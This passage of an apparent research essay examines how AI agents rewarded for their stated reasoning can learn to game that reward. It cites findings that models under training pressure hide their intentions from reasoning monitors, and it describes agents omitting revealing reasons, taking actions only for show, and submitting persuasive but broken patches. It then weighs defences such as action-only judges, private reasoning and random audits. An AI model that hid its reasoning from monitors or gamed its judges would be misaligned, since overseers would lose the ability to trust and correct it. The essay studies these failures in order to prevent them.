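The penalty came from a mistake in a training setup, not from an outcome-blind judge. It targeted signs of shortcuts, whereas a process judge may reward many other qualities, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what such a judge would cause. But the same mechanism applies whenever a reward depends on stated reasons. A model can earn more by changing what it states, and leaving out a reason that reveals a shortcut may be easier than giving up the shortcut. An outcome-blind judge may be especially easy to mislead this way because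 it has less evidence to check a good explanation against.

Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reported similar evidence earlier in *CoT Monitoring*. They found that including a monitor of written reasoning in the reward helped when training pressure was light, but models under stronger pressure learned to hide their intentions. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi concludes from that work that developers should train only on the final output and never on the reasoning they use to detect misbehavior, because training on that reasoning teaches the model to defeat the detector.

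That rule conflicts with some of the rewards meant to encourage sound process, such as the score for written reasoning in *Trade-R1*.

### Making persuasion less profitable

One option is to score the agent's actions instead of its stated reasons. The judge would see the agent's tool calls, their outputs and the resulting edits, but not its thoughts or closing message. For the Django bug, the judge could give credit for reproducing the crash before editing the code, but not for a paragraph about careful testing. Ghafouri's results suggest that hiding the reasoning need not make a judge less accurate, since his judges found planted errors at least as well without it. However, he tested only detection and did not train an agent against the judges. Li, Hu and Wang trained an agent on scores for its tool calls, and it outperformed one trained on ratings of final answers, but they did not compare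 judges with and without access to the agent's reasons.

Agents can also take actions for show. If the judge rewards visible checks, an agent could rerun a test that will predictably pass or open files it does not need. Such behavior at least leaves evidence in the record and takes the agent time, and a designer can penalize it as wasted effort. A judge that sees only actions also cannot tell whether the agent chose a good edit for a good reason or by accident, which matters if the developer wants to reward sound decisions.

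A developer can also let the agent reason in private, without that reasoning affecting its reward, and score only the plan or rationale it submits. The private reasoning then remains useful for monitoring. Google's comparison run tested part of this idea directly, and the result was encouraging, since the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. But the run measured how openly the model wrote about hacking, and a model can keep taking shortcuts while discussing them freely. Someone still has to read the private reasoning and decide what to do about it, without turning that decision into a reward. The agent can also still embellish the rationale it submits.

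Liang and colleagues tested a third approach, which gives the evaluator simulated consequences. It worked well on their shopping tasks, but it depends on a simulator that an agent cannot easily exploit. For code, the closest equivalent would be to run the program, which would reintroduce test results and their faults.

A developer can also hide outcomes from the judge but check a random sample of runs against what really happened. In the shopping study, immediate ratings did not distinguish the two chatbots, but their true utility differed by 0.59. Given how much utility varied between customers, checking about 25 purchases per chatbot would reveal a gap that large roughly 80% of the time, if the purchases were independent. This calculation is about detecting a bad reward and doesn't show how well training with audits would work. Goel and colleagues used an outside check to decide when to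 stop training, but it came from a stronger judge rather than real outcomes, because nobody carried out their plans.

Developers can also use audits to adjust the reward. Suppose a persuasive but broken patch earns 0.2 more from the judge than an honest one, and the developer checks 5% of patches and deducts 5 points from each one that fails. A patch that always fails would lose 0.25 on average, more than the 0.2 it gained by deceiving the judge. But the sensible Django patch also fails the hidden test every time, so it would lose the same average of 0.25. The auditor would have to find out why a patch failed before deducting anything.
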